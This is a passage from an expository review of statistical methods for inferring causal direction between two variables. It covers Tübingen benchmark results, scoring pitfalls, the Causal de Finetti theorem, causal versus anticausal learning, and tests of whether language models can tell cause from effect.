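One of the best and simplest versions of IGCI divides each variable's standard deviation by its range and chooses the variable with the larger ratio as the cause. A few extreme values stretch the range and lower the ratio, so the rule tends to label the variable with outliers as the effect. It did about as well on the real pairs as the original versions and was robust to the perturbations, but it did no better than chance on the simulated pairs.

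This rule has little to do with the theory behind IGCI. If X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y = X², the ratio is 0.289 for X and 0.298 for Y, so the rule wrongly chooses Y as the cause, whereas comparing the exact entropies correctly gives X. The rule may succeed on real data because real effects tend to have more outliers, since many influences act on them, or because the people who assembled the collection picked causes, such as age, that have natural limits. In the second case, the rule's success would be an artefact of the collection, and nobody has ruled this out.

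### How many pairs would be enough?

The accuracy of random guessing on n independent pairs has a standard error of 0.5/√n. For 37 pairs, that is about 8 percentage points, so random guessing will score between 34% and 66% about 95% of the time.

Testing many methods makes a lucky score more likely. If 37 methods all guessed independently on 37 pairs, the best would typically get about two thirds of them right. Mooij and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by 37, which gives about 0.14%. A score then has to be about 3.2 standard errors above 50%. For an accuracy of 65%, this means:

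3.2 × 0.5/√n = 0.15, so n ≈ 114

The researchers estimated that they would need about 120 pairs for 65% accuracy to be significant, a little over three times the 37 they had. With 37 pairs, a method needed about 76% accuracy, and none of theirs was significantly better than chance. Even if they had tested only one method, they would have needed about 43 pairs for 65% to be significant.

They concluded that collecting more pairs should take priority over developing more methods. Since then, the collection has gained eight pairs and researchers have published dozens of methods.

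### Why the same method gets different scores

In December 2025, Brogueira and Figueiredo published results for nine existing methods on the Tübingen pairs. Accuracy was 71.5% for SLOPE, 70.2% for comparing regression errors, and 65.1% for IGCI. The additive-noise method, one of the best in 2016, was only 39.7% accurate. To save computing time, Brogueira and Figueiredo had replaced its usual independence test with Hoeffding's D, which uses only the ranks of the values. In April 2026, they ran the method again with code from a public toolbox, and it was 60.4% accurate.

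They do not explain the change, but the choice of test could plausibly reverse many decisions. The method compares the amount of dependence in each direction, and both amounts may be small. One test may be more sensitive to a shift in the residuals' average and another to a change in their spread, so the two can disagree about which direction has less dependence. Tests also differ in how they handle repeated values, which are common in these data.

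Tests on simulated data suggest that the toolbox code itself has problems. It was right 51.2% of the time on 100 simulated pairs with additive noise, where the method should excel. RESIT, another implementation of the same idea, was right on all 100 in *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026). So neither 39.7% nor 60.4% is good evidence against the theory of additive noise.

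The 2016 study had already found large effects of this kind. The entropy-based version of the additive-noise method reached 69% accuracy with one way of estimating entropy and fell below chance with another that ignored repeated values. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) reports accuracies of 66.3% and 54.1% for two versions of the same test on 98 of the data sets.

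### The best recent results

Published scores are hard to compare because researchers use different subsets of the pairs, different weights and different rules for undecided cases. In *One Ruler*, Stienstra (2026) had an AI agent evaluate several methods under one set of rules, with official weights, no tuning and a decision on every pair. One was a simple new method that uses an ordinary file compressor. The method sorts the values of Y by X, records the differences between neighbouring values and compresses them. It then does the same with X sorted by Y. If Y is a smooth function of X plus noise, the first list of differences should usually compress better.

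*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) tested a pretrained network of the same name against other methods on 102 pairs. The table shows these results alongside the two sets of results from Brogueira and Figueiredo. SLOPPY is a later relative of SLOPE.

| Accuracy (%) | Brogueira and Figueiredo, December 2025 | Brogueira and Figueiredo, April 2026 | Stienstra, June 2026 | Blöbaum and colleagues, June 2026 |
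|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Additive noise** | 39.7 | 60.4 | – | – |
| **IGCI** | 65.1 | 60.9 | 66.1 | – |
| **Regression errors** | 70.2 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 63.7 |
| **SLOPE** | 71.5 | 73.3 | 77.2 | – |
| **SLOPPY** | – | 72.6 | – | 69.8 |
| **File compressor** | – | – | 74.7 | – |
| **FoundCause** | – | – | – | 68.4 |

The best methods score between 70% and 80%, and the differences between them are too small to rank them. On the 100 pairs distributed with SLOPE's code, the compressor scored 76.0% and SLOPE 77.2%. SLOPE alone was right on 20 pairs and the compressor alone on 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

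The evidence that some methods beat chance on these pairs is stronger now than it was in 2016. Stienstra reports a p-value of about 4 in 10 million for the compressor, but that matches what you get if you treat all 102 pairs as independent. With 37 independent pairs, it would be about 3 in 1,000. This is still fairly strong evidence for a method whose settings Stienstra fixed in advance.

Higher published figures, such as SLOPE's original score of 82.4%, usually come from more generous scoring rules. Stienstra found that the results stored by SLOPE's creators give 77.2% if SLOPE has to decide every pair, but 81.7% if the two pairs on which it abstained are left out. Two pairs can make that much difference because a pair that is the only one from its data set has a full weight of one.

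Choosing a method's settings after seeing the scores has a similar effect. The 70.7% score for regression errors depends on a type of function that the method's creators had found to work best on real data. With a function chosen in advance, Stienstra got only 63–65%, close to the 63.7% that Blöbaum and colleagues got with cubic polynomials. A method called GRCI has a reported accuracy of 82%, but Brogueira and Figueiredo advise caution because it requires training on the benchmark.

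The weights can change which method scores higher. Without weights, FoundCause was right on 78 of the 102 pairs (76.5%) and SLOPPY on about 60%, but with the official weights SLOPPY was slightly ahead. FoundCause evidently did better on the large families of similar pairs, which matter less for estimating how a method will do on a new kind of data.

The highest recent figure, 90.0%, is not comparable with any of these because it is an average over 19 benchmarks, most of them simulated. Klippert, Huynh and Marx (2026) report it in *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* for their method LOSCAR, which fits location-scale noise models using a network pretrained on tables. A rival method, ROCHE, averaged 89.5% on the same benchmarks but was only 53.0% accurate on the Tübingen pairs when Brogueira and Figueiredo tested it.

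### Rounding, rescaling and a shared cue

Success on simulated pairs may say little about success on the Tübingen pairs. In these results from Brogueira and Figueiredo's April 2026 paper, the ranking is reversed. CAM is a method for additive noise, and ROCHE is designed for location-scale noise:

| Accuracy (%) | Simulated pairs with additive noise | Tübingen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **CAM** | 100 | 52.3 |
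| **ROCHE** | 100 | 53.0 |
| **Regression errors** | 18 | 70.5 |
| **SLOPE** | 18 | 73.3 |

A short calculation suggests why the last two methods behave so similarly. Both rescale the variables to the same range before comparing errors. If the fitted functions are straight lines and r is the correlation, the mean squared errors are:

Error in predicting Y = (SD of Y / range of Y)² × (1 − r²)

Error in predicting X = (SD of X / range of X)² × (1 − r²)

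The factor 1 − r² is the same in both directions, so the error is smaller when the supposed cause has the larger ratio of standard deviation to range. For a linear relationship, comparing regression errors is therefore the same as using the simple ratio from the 2016 study. SLOPE's logarithmic scale does not change which error is smaller, so it gives the same answer when it fits a straight line in both directions. Curved functions provide other evidence, but much of these methods' success on the Tübingen pairs may come from this ratio. If so, their agreement is not independent confirmation, and they could all be wrong on data where causes have more outliers than effects.

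Rescaling both variables to the same variance removes the cue. With straight-line fits, both errors then equal 1 − r², so comparing them can't show which variable is the cause. Stienstra found that this version of the regression-error method did no better than chance.

If the data aren't rescaled, the choice of units can determine which variable a method picks as the cause. In many simulations, each effect is the sum of its causes and some noise, so variances tend to grow from cause to effect, and picking the variable with the smaller variance as the cause often works. Reisach and others described this pattern, which they call var-sortability, in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*. In real data, however, the units are arbitrary. In the German weather data, altitude varies far more than temperature if it is measured in metres, but less if it is measured in kilometres. Klippert and colleagues therefore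 standardised all their data sets.

Rounding is harder to undo because it discards digits. The file compressor was right about 80% of the time when both variables had more than 50 distinct values, but only 42% of the time when the variable with fewer distinct values had between 15 and 50, as in about a third of the pairs. Sorting a coarse variable, or sorting the data by one, can create long runs of equal values, which compress well for reasons unrelated to causation. The compressor had another problem in a noise-free test, where it should have had no evidence of direction but was right 78% of the time for one curve and never for another.

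Accuracy also depends on the number of observations. On the longer data sets, the compressor was 76.7% accurate with all the data. With random samples of about 30 observations, it was no better than chance, and with up to 250 it was only 55–61% accurate.

### Hidden confounders

A hidden confounder does not always make these methods less accurate. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* reports that RESIT was right on 82 of 100 simulated pairs with a confounder and on 78 of 100 in a similar collection without one. IGCI was right on 45 with the confounder and 37 without it. In these simulations, however, X still caused Y, so there was a correct direction to find.

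The stork example is harder because neither variable causes the other. Stienstra simulated 500 pairs with a direct effect and 500 in which a hidden common cause explained the whole dependence. A method that must choose a direction will always be wrong about the second group, so ideally its confidence should be lower for those pairs. The file compressor's typical score was about six times smaller for the confounded pairs, so a low score is a useful warning. SLOPE's confidence was slightly higher for the confounded pairs, so it would have given no warning.

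FoundCause has a separate output for hidden confounders, but it is not yet reliable. Blöbaum and colleagues hid 15% of the variables in 14 benchmark data sets with more than two variables, then scored how well FoundCause found the pairs that shared a hidden cause. It scored 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best and both missed pairs and false alarms lower the score. Two competing methods scored even lower.

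Real pairs may need to be tested for confounding. The review by Prakash, Xia and Erosheva describes work by Schkoda and Drton that sorts the Tübingen pairs into three groups. A linear model without confounding fits the first group, a linear model with one hidden confounder fits the second, and the third probably needs nonlinear methods. A good fit does not prove that a confounder exists, but the second group shows that confounding is a plausible explanation for some of the standard examples.

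### Scientific uses and checks against experiments

Scientists have used such methods to study sleep and depression, nitrogen oxides from a coal-fired power plant, and genetics. Of the five applied studies that Prakash, Xia and Erosheva compared, three did not allow an undecided result. Two genetic studies calculated p-values by shuffling the data many times and comparing the real result with the shuffled ones. Shuffling destroys any relationship between the variables, so it shows what to expect if they are unrelated, but not how often the method would give the same answer if the causal direction were reversed.

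Experiments have matched many transcription factors, which are proteins that switch genes on or off, to the genes they control, so researchers can use these pairs to check the methods' answers. In 2012, Alexander Statnikov and colleagues used such pairs from three organisms to test two-variable methods on gene expression data. IGCI with a Gaussian reference was often right and usually beat the other methods. Mooij and colleagues cite this study among the earlier successes that made their own results for IGCI surprising. On the Tübingen pairs, the Gaussian version scored only 54.5% in Stienstra's test. One possible reason for the difference is that every cause in the genetic data was a transcription factor. If the activity of genes for transcription factors typically has a different distribution from that of other genes, a method could succeed by detecting that difference, which would not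 help with other kinds of data.

Klippert and colleagues tested methods on two other systems with more than two variables. One was the light tunnel, a laboratory device built to have a known causal structure. The data had 10,000 observations of 20 variables, which are linked by 39 causal arrows. LOSCAR put the effect before the cause for 12 of the arrows. A version of RESIT that assumes additive noise did so for 38, far worse than guessing. FoundCause made no such errors, but Klippert and colleagues caution that comparisons with pretrained networks are difficult here because the way the device generates its data is public.

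The other system was a network of signalling proteins in human immune cells, which biologists have studied through both observation and experiment. Most methods performed about equally well on it, and the pretrained networks did worse. But researchers have challenged the accepted causal graph for these proteins, so some of the methods' apparent errors may be errors in the graph.

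## How does causal direction affect learning when data change?

Each Tübingen pair is a single data set, so a method has to infer the direction from one joint distribution. Data from several environments provide more evidence. If only P(cause) differs between environments, P(effect given cause) stays the same, but P(effect) and P(cause given effect) both change, as they did in the toy table when P(X = 1) rose from 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher can infer the direction from this pattern. If the direction is already known, the researcher can work out which parts of a trained model will still be right after a change, and whether more unlabelled data would improve the model.

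### The Causal de Finetti theorem

A sequence of random variables is exchangeable if reordering it doesn't change its joint distribution. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that every infinite exchangeable sequence of binary variables has the same structure as the earlier urn example, in which a parameter is chosen at random and the draws are independent given that parameter. In *Causal de Finetti* (2022), Guo, Tóth and colleagues proved a version for pairs of variables.

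In their example, a patient's symptom X causes a doctor's diagnosis Y. Suppose the pairs from a hospital are exchangeable and also meet this condition for every n:

Y₁, …, Yₙ are independent of Xₙ₊₁, given X₁, …, Xₙ

In other words, if we know the symptoms of the first n patients, the next patient's symptom tells us nothing more about their diagnoses. The theorem states that the joint distribution then has this form:

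P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ P(yₙ given xₙ, ψ) P(xₙ given θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

Here θ determines how common the symptom is in the hospital, and ψ determines how its doctors turn symptoms into diagnoses. The two parameters are statistically independent across hospitals. The principle of independent mechanisms therefore has an ordinary statistical meaning, because many hospitals provide a sample of both parameters.

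The theorem also leads to a test that needs only two patients from each hospital. If X causes Y, the first patient's symptom, X₁, is independent of the second patient's diagnosis, Y₂, given X₂. If Y causes X, X₁ is independent of Y₂ given Y₁.

For example, suppose the symptom affects 20% of patients in half of the hospitals and 80% in the other half. A diagnosis matches the symptom except for errors, which occur at a rate of 10% in half of the hospitals and 30% in the other half, regardless of how common the symptom is. The probability that the second patient gets a positive diagnosis is then:

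| What we know | If X₁ = 1 | If X₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **X₂ = 1** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Y₁ = 1** | 0.61 | 0.41 |

The first row fits "X causes Y", because X₁ makes no difference once we know X₂. The second row rules out "Y causes X". Even after a positive diagnosis, learning that the first patient really had the symptom is evidence that the symptom is common in that hospital.

Guo and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind, with two observations per environment and both parameters drawn at random. They ran both tests, plus a third for no connection between X and Y, and chose the answer with the highest p-value. They repeated this 100 times at each setting, with between 100 and 4,000 environments, and accuracy rose to 100%.

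Unlike additive-noise methods, this test does not restrict the function that connects cause and effect. But it needs many environments that differ from one another. If θ and ψ were the same everywhere, all patients would be independent draws, and both independences would hold whatever the direction. The test therefore cannot determine the direction from a single list such as the German weather stations, even if its entries are exchangeable. Brogueira and Figueiredo base SynthNN's training data on the theorem, but SynthNN infers the direction from each data set separately and does not use this test.

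The parameters must also be independent across environments. Suppose doctors who often see the symptom make fewer mistakes, so the error rate is 10% where the symptom is common and 30% where it is rare. The first row of the table then becomes 0.89 and 0.80, and the data fit neither direction. The method also assumes no hidden common cause.

### Does the correct model adapt faster?

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) proposed inferring causal direction from how fast a model adapts when the data change. They conjectured that a model with the correct direction would adapt faster because it has less to update. If the weather gets wetter, for example, a model that stores P(rain) and P(umbrella given rain) has to update only P(rain).

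They tested this on simulated variables with ten possible values each. Both models first learned the original joint distribution equally well. The researchers then replaced P(cause) with another random distribution and let the models learn from new observations, one at a time. The causal model needed to change 9 free parameters, compared with 99 for the reverse model. Over 10,000 runs, the causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 observations and disappeared with enough data.

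To infer an unknown causal direction, the learning algorithm started by assigning equal probability to both models. After each short episode of adaptation, it shifted some probability towards the model that had predicted the new data better. The probability assigned to the correct direction approached 100% within 500 episodes, although the data had no labels showing what had changed.

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found the argument from counting parameters incomplete. The standard guarantees for gradient descent, the learning procedure in these experiments, do not depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how far the parameters have to move:

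expected error after T steps ≤ (δ/c + cB²) / (2√T)

δ is the squared distance between the old parameters and the best new ones, c sets the size of the steps, and B limits how strongly one observation can affect the parameters. Only δ differs between the two models.

For variables with K values, if P(cause) changes, δ is provably at least K times larger for the reverse model. By Bayes' rule, each of the K rows of P(cause given effect) moves by as much as P(cause) does on a logarithmic scale. P(effect) usually moves as well.

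The result is different if someone intervenes on the effect, setting it at random without regard to the cause. Applying their distance to the toy table gives:

| Change | δ for "X causes Y" | δ for "Y causes X" |
|---|---|---|
| **P(X = 1) rises from 0.3 to 0.6** | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| **Y set to 1 with probability 0.6** | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| **Y set to 1 with probability 0.34** | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| **Y set to 1 with probability 0.95** | 13.5 | 11.3 |

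The causal model has the shorter distance only if the new probability of Y = 1 is between about 0.43 and 0.83. If that probability stays at 0.34, the reverse model doesn't have to change P(Y). If it rises to 0.95, the reverse model makes this large change once, in P(Y), while the causal model has to make it in both rows of P(Y given X).

Le Priol and colleagues also ran simulations with 20 values per variable. They first drew the distributions as Bengio and colleagues had. The causal model adapted faster after an intervention on the cause, but the reverse model adapted faster after an intervention on the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it adapted faster on average when the two interventions were equally common.

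They also found that this way of drawing distributions reveals the direction even when nothing changes, because it tends to make P(effect) more even than P(cause). When they removed this clue, the causal model had only a slight advantage after a change to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after an intervention on the effect. Adaptation speed is therefore good evidence if we know the cause's distribution changed, but then we already know which variable is the cause. If we don't know what changed, the model that adapts faster may be the wrong one.

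Later results are also modest. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other modular models, though they overfitted less when there were few new observations.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

In most machine learning tasks, people want predictions and do not ask which variable is the cause. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argued that the direction still matters. They distinguish causal prediction, of an effect from its cause, from anticausal prediction, of a cause from its effect. Common examples of anticausal prediction are diagnosing a disease from its symptoms and recognising a handwritten digit, where the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image.

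The main hypothesis concerns semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples, where both input and output are known, and many unlabelled inputs. The unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of P(input). In causal prediction, the input is the cause, and by the principle of independent mechanisms P(cause) contains no information about P(effect given cause), so unlabelled inputs should not help. In anticausal prediction, the input is the effect, and P(effect) may contain information about P(cause given effect), so they can help.

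In the earlier example of a binary cause whose effect has two humps, the dip between the humps in a plot of unlabelled effects shows where to draw the boundary. A few labelled examples are then enough to show which hump belongs to which value of the cause. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011), an earlier paper by Schölkopf and three co-authors, notes that some algorithms work this way, fitting a Gaussian for each class to labelled and unlabelled data together. In causal prediction, two humps in the inputs would not show where the output changes.

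Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, derive the negative half of the hypothesis from Bayes' rule. Let θ be the parameters of P(cause) and ψ those of the mechanism. If we consider them independent before seeing any data, our beliefs afterwards are:

P(θ, ψ given all data) = P(θ given all causes) × P(ψ given labelled pairs)

The unlabelled causes do not appear in the second factor, so they cannot affect what we believe about the mechanism.

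Unlabelled causes can change our estimate of ψ if we start by assuming that θ and ψ are related. In one of Geiger and Kern's examples, the effect is the cause plus noise, θ is the mean of the cause, and ψ is the mean of the noise. Both parameters have a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.75. If we learn from unlimited unlabelled causes that θ is 1, our best guess for ψ rises from 0 to 0.75, even though we have observed no effects. All the information about ψ comes from the assumed correlation, so a false assumption would make the guess worse.

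Schölkopf and colleagues point out that extra, unpaired observations of the effect can help with causal prediction, because P(effect) depends on the mechanism. If the noise is additive, for example, these observations may reveal the shape of the noise distribution.

### Input shift and label shift

The direction also determines how a model should respond when it moves to a new population:

| What changes | Predicting the effect | Predicting the cause |
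|---|---|---|
| **P(cause)** | The old conditional distribution still holds. | It must be recalculated. |
| **P(effect given cause)** | It must be learned again. | It must be learned again or recalculated. |

When P(cause) changes in a causal prediction task, the distribution of inputs changes but P(output given input) stays the same. Researchers call this covariate shift, or input shift. It can still cause errors if the model is too simple. Suppose the effect is the square of the cause, and someone fits a straight line. The best line has a slope of 1 if the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but a slope of 3 if they are spread evenly from 1 to 2. A line fitted to the first range therefore predicts badly on the second, even though the mechanism is the same.

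When P(cause) changes in an anticausal task, the labels have a new distribution. This is label shift, also known as prior probability shift. P(effect given cause) stays the same, so Bayes' rule gives the new prediction:

P_new(cause given effect) = P(effect given cause) × P_new(cause) / P_new(effect)

Suppose that X in the toy table is a disease and Y is a symptom. In the original population, where 30% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has it with probability 0.79. In a clinic where only 1% of patients have the disease, this probability is 0.08, so a model trained on the original population would greatly overestimate it.

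Unlabelled data can be enough to correct this. If 58% of patients in a new clinic have the symptom, and it still occurs in 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, the share p with the disease must satisfy 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.58. This gives p = 0.6 and requires no diagnoses from the new clinic.

The correction fails if the mechanism has changed instead. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a symptom can no longer be used to detect a disease if the shift affects how the disease produces it. Suppose 30% of patients still have the disease, but a new variant causes the symptom in only half of them. The symptom's overall frequency falls to 22%, just as it would if the disease had become half as common. Someone who assumed label shift would put the risk of disease for a patient without the symptom at 2%, when it is 19%.

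When the symptom is binary, unlabelled data cannot distinguish these two explanations. For continuous variables, Schölkopf and colleagues sketch ways to tell them apart under further assumptions, such as additive Gaussian noise. Collecting some new diagnoses is more practical. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) studies how to adapt anticausal models with a few labelled examples from the new population, and notes that theorists have given this problem relatively little attention.

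### Evidence from semi-supervised learning

Schölkopf and colleagues tested their hypothesis by re-analysing three published comparisons of semi-supervised and ordinary methods. They sorted the data sets by causal direction. A data set counted as anticausal or confounded if at least one input was an effect of the output or shared a hidden cause with it:

| Comparison | Causal | Anticausal or confounded |
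|---|---|---|
| **8 classification benchmarks** | 1 data set, no significant improvement | Improvement in most |
| **26 data sets from the UCI repository** | 3 data sets, no significant improvement | Improvement in several |
| **31 regression data sets** | 9 data sets, usually little improvement (p = 0.65) | 7 data sets, improvement in all (p = 0.016) |

The remaining data sets were too unclear to classify. All three results fit the hypothesis, but they include only 13 causal data sets. With seven data sets, 0.016 is the smallest p-value the test can produce, so it means only that all seven improved. The researchers call their classification subjective, although they classified the regression data before analysing the results. They add that some methods in the first comparison had access to the test inputs, which could have improved their scores regardless of causal direction.

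Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, ran a larger study of language tasks. They determined each task's causal direction from how people had produced the data. An article causes its summary, so predicting the summary from the article is causal. A reviewer's opinion causes the text of the review, so inferring the opinion from the text is anticausal. Some tasks, such as question answering, can be either. For the SQuAD data set, people chose a passage and then wrote a question about it, so answering the question is anticausal. For Natural Questions, people started with real search queries, so answering them is causal.

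They collected published results for semi-supervised learning and for domain adaptation, which adjusts a model trained in one setting, or domain, using a few labelled examples from another. The table shows the average improvement, with standard deviations in brackets:

| | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Semi-supervised learning** | +0.04 (4.23), 55 results | +1.70 (2.05), 50 results | 0.011 |
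| **Domain adaptation** | +5.18 (6.57), 22 results | +1.26 (1.79), 11 results | 0.023 |

The semi-supervised result is the best evidence so far for the hypothesis, but the standard deviations are so large that causal direction predicts individual results poorly. The p-values were also calculated as if the results were independent, which is doubtful if several come from the same study or task.

The domain adaptation result is harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues expected larger improvements on causal tasks because the mechanism should be the same in both domains. But if a model had already learned that mechanism, it should do well in the new domain without adaptation, so adapting it would improve it little.

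Jin and colleagues also controlled the causal direction in an experiment. They encrypted English sentences by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, then added random errors to either the English or the encrypted text, making that text the effect. Unlabelled data improved anticausal translation by 38 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, but causal translation by only 2 to 4 points. The gap may have other causes. The causal task required the model to reproduce random errors, which limits how well any method could do, while the anticausal task required it to remove them, which the semi-supervised method gave it practice in doing.

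Finally, they compared description lengths for six sets of translated sentences whose original language was known. In five of the six, describing the original first and then the translation took fewer bits than the reverse. For English and Spanish, and for Spanish and French, the shorter order depended on which language was the original, as the theory predicts. For English and French, starting with English was shorter whichever language was the original, so the difference probably had more to do with the languages or the models than with the causal direction.

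### Objections and later work

Semi-supervised methods usually rely on non-causal assumptions, for example that inputs in the same cluster have the same label, or that the output varies smoothly where inputs are dense. A critic could say that these assumptions explain when unlabelled data help, and that causal direction adds nothing.

Schölkopf and colleagues reply that each assumption links P(input) to P(output given input), a link that independent mechanisms rule out in causal prediction. A mechanism that is smooth everywhere involves no such link, because knowing where the inputs are dense would not help. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) makes a similar point about co-training, in which two models learn from different sets of inputs. A well-known co-training theorem assumes that the sets are independent given the label, as we would expect if the label causes both.

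This reply is convincing for the methods it covers, but unlabelled inputs can also help without such a link. In the straight-line example, they contain no information about the mechanism, but they show which range of inputs matters and therefore which line will have the smallest error. So the claim that unlabelled inputs cannot help with causal prediction is strictly true only if the model is flexible enough to represent the mechanism.

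*Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, notes that we do not always know whether an input is a cause or an effect, though medical knowledge often settles the question. Photographs are a harder case. If annotators label a photograph after looking at it, the photograph causes the label, so predicting the label should be causal and unlabelled photographs should not help. But semi-supervised methods work well on images. This may be because the object in front of the camera causes both the photograph and the label, which would make the task confounded. That explanation is plausible, but it would be easy to reclassify any other inconvenient data set the same way after seeing the result.

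Many real tasks also have several kinds of input. Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, distinguish causes of the label, effects of the label, and other causes of those effects. In diagnosing a heart condition, for example, a patient's age might be a cause, a fast pulse an effect, and recent exercise another cause of the fast pulse. Their method takes the causal graph as given, learns each mechanism from labelled and unlabelled data, and then generates artificial labelled examples to train a classifier. They report that it outperformed all the methods they compared it with, on both simulated and real data. This result suggests that causal knowledge is useful in practice, but it does not directly test the 2012 hypothesis, which is the method's starting point. They also cite a proof of the hypothesis for one class of parametric models.

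## Can language models tell cause from effect?

A language model can use the names of variables, and its training text contains countless statements about what causes what. The question of whether it can tell cause from effect may refer to any of three tasks:

- **Names.** The model gets the words "altitude" and "temperature" and has to name the cause. It gets no data.
- **Numbers.** The model gets the 349 pairs of numbers from the German weather stations, without headings or units. This is the statistical cause-effect problem.
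- **Formal descriptions.** The model gets a statement such as "A and B are independent, and both correlate with C" and has to work out what follows about causes. Knowing about mountains or weather doesn't help.

A language model's success at one causal task is a poor predictor of its success at others. In 2023, GPT-4 was almost perfect at telling cause from effect when given the variables' names, but only slightly better than guessing when given formal descriptions.

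### Direction from variable names

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan gave language models only the variable names from the Tübingen pairs. GPT-4 was right about 97% of the time. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 96% for GPT-4, 89% for GPT-3.5 and 80% for GPT-3 on a repeat of the test. The best statistical methods get 70–80% of the pairs right.

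The comparison is misleading because the statistical methods never see the variables' names. Mooij and colleagues also chose the cause and effect labels by thinking about what the variables mean, so a model that judges from names repeats the procedure that produced the labels. Its score measures how far it agrees with well-informed people about altitude, age and rent, not how it would do on a pair whose direction nobody knows yet, where a discovery method would be most useful.

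Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) add in *Causal Parrots* that some of the pairs are odd. In one, X is the week of the measurement and Y is the protein content of cows' milk. They doubt that a correct guess about such a pair shows any understanding of causes.

Kıcıman and his co-authors also checked whether GPT-4 had memorised the benchmark. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) report in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* that GPT-4, given part of a table from the benchmark, correctly filled in 61% of the rest, so the benchmark was almost certainly in its training text. This doesn't show that GPT-4 got the causal directions from the benchmark, because it could have learned from thousands of other texts that age affects height.

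Testing a language model on causal graphs that are newer than the model reduces the role of memory. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, first gave language models the name of a standard graph and a list of its variables, and asked for the arrows. The answers were perfect for three small textbook graphs, but the same test produced no correct arrows for four graphs that experts had published more recently.

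They then tried a method that builds a graph by questioning a language model step by step. They measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100% and falls if the method misses arrows or adds false ones. The method scored 93% on Asia, a textbook graph about lung disease, and 54% on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease. The gap is probably partly due to the model having memorized Asia, but the new graph is also harder. Five experts worked on it, and it includes every arrow that at least two of them agreed on. The experts disagreed so much that a sixth might not have scored very highly either.

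Another option is to keep an old graph and rename its variables. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) describes tests that replaced the real names with those of animals, colours or atoms. The F1 score of one language-model method fell from 94% to 62% on one network, and that of another fell from 92% to 25%. Renaming hides the benchmark from the models but also removes the meaning of the original names, so we can't tell from the drop whether the models had relied on memory of the benchmark or on what the names meant.

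Three studies from 2026 looked for memorised benchmarks more directly:

- In *DMCD* (2026), researchers asked their language model to complete sentences from the papers behind the benchmarks, and to identify each data set from its variables. They found no evidence that memorised graphs explained their results.
- For *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 rated how recognisable 26 networks were after researchers had disguised their variable names. Most of the remaining causal information came from the ordinary meaning of words such as "rainfall", "runoff" and "yield". Using a language model did not help more with the recognisable networks.
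- *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) tested whether models could list the variables of six benchmarks. They recalled few of them, except for the network of signalling proteins in immune cells. A failure to recall does not prove that a benchmark was absent from the training text.

Models can often judge causal direction from the meaning of the variables' names, without having memorised the benchmark. But their knowledge of those meanings may still come from remembering many similar sentences. Feng and colleagues examined this with OLMo, a small language model whose training text is public. That text contains 13,652 statements that smoking causes lung cancer and 99 that lung cancer causes smoking. OLMo was more accurate about relations that appeared more often in its training text.

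Common relations might also be easier for other reasons, so the researchers invented 100 causal relations between things that don't exist, such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted each relation into documents between 0 and 1,000 times and trained OLMo on the result. Accuracy rose with the number of mentions. Adding statements of the reverse relation made OLMo less confident in the correct one. Repetition alone was therefore enough to teach this model a causal direction, although larger models may depend on it less.

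### Direction from unnamed numbers

No one seems to have published a test of current language models on the Tübingen columns with the names removed. The closest studies either keep the names or use a different kind of data.

*CausalBN-Bench* (2024) found that models did better on small and medium-sized networks when the prompt included tables of numbers as well as variable names, but gained little on large ones. *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated separately how much models gain from their knowledge of the names and from the numbers, and found that the names helped greatly even when the models also had the data. Both results are from older models, and neither shows that a model can infer the causal direction from numbers alone.

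*Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) uses a pretrained language model to estimate probabilities rather than prompting it for a causal judgment. Given two sequences of events from a single run of a system, the model estimates their joint probability in both orders, as P(X) × P(Y given X) and as P(Y) × P(X given Y). By the product rule, these are equal for any one joint distribution, so they can differ only if the model's estimates in the two orders are inconsistent, for instance because one order is easier for the model to predict.

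This resembles the methods that choose the direction with the shorter description. One order may be easier for a language model for reasons unrelated to causation, as with the translated sentences in English and French.

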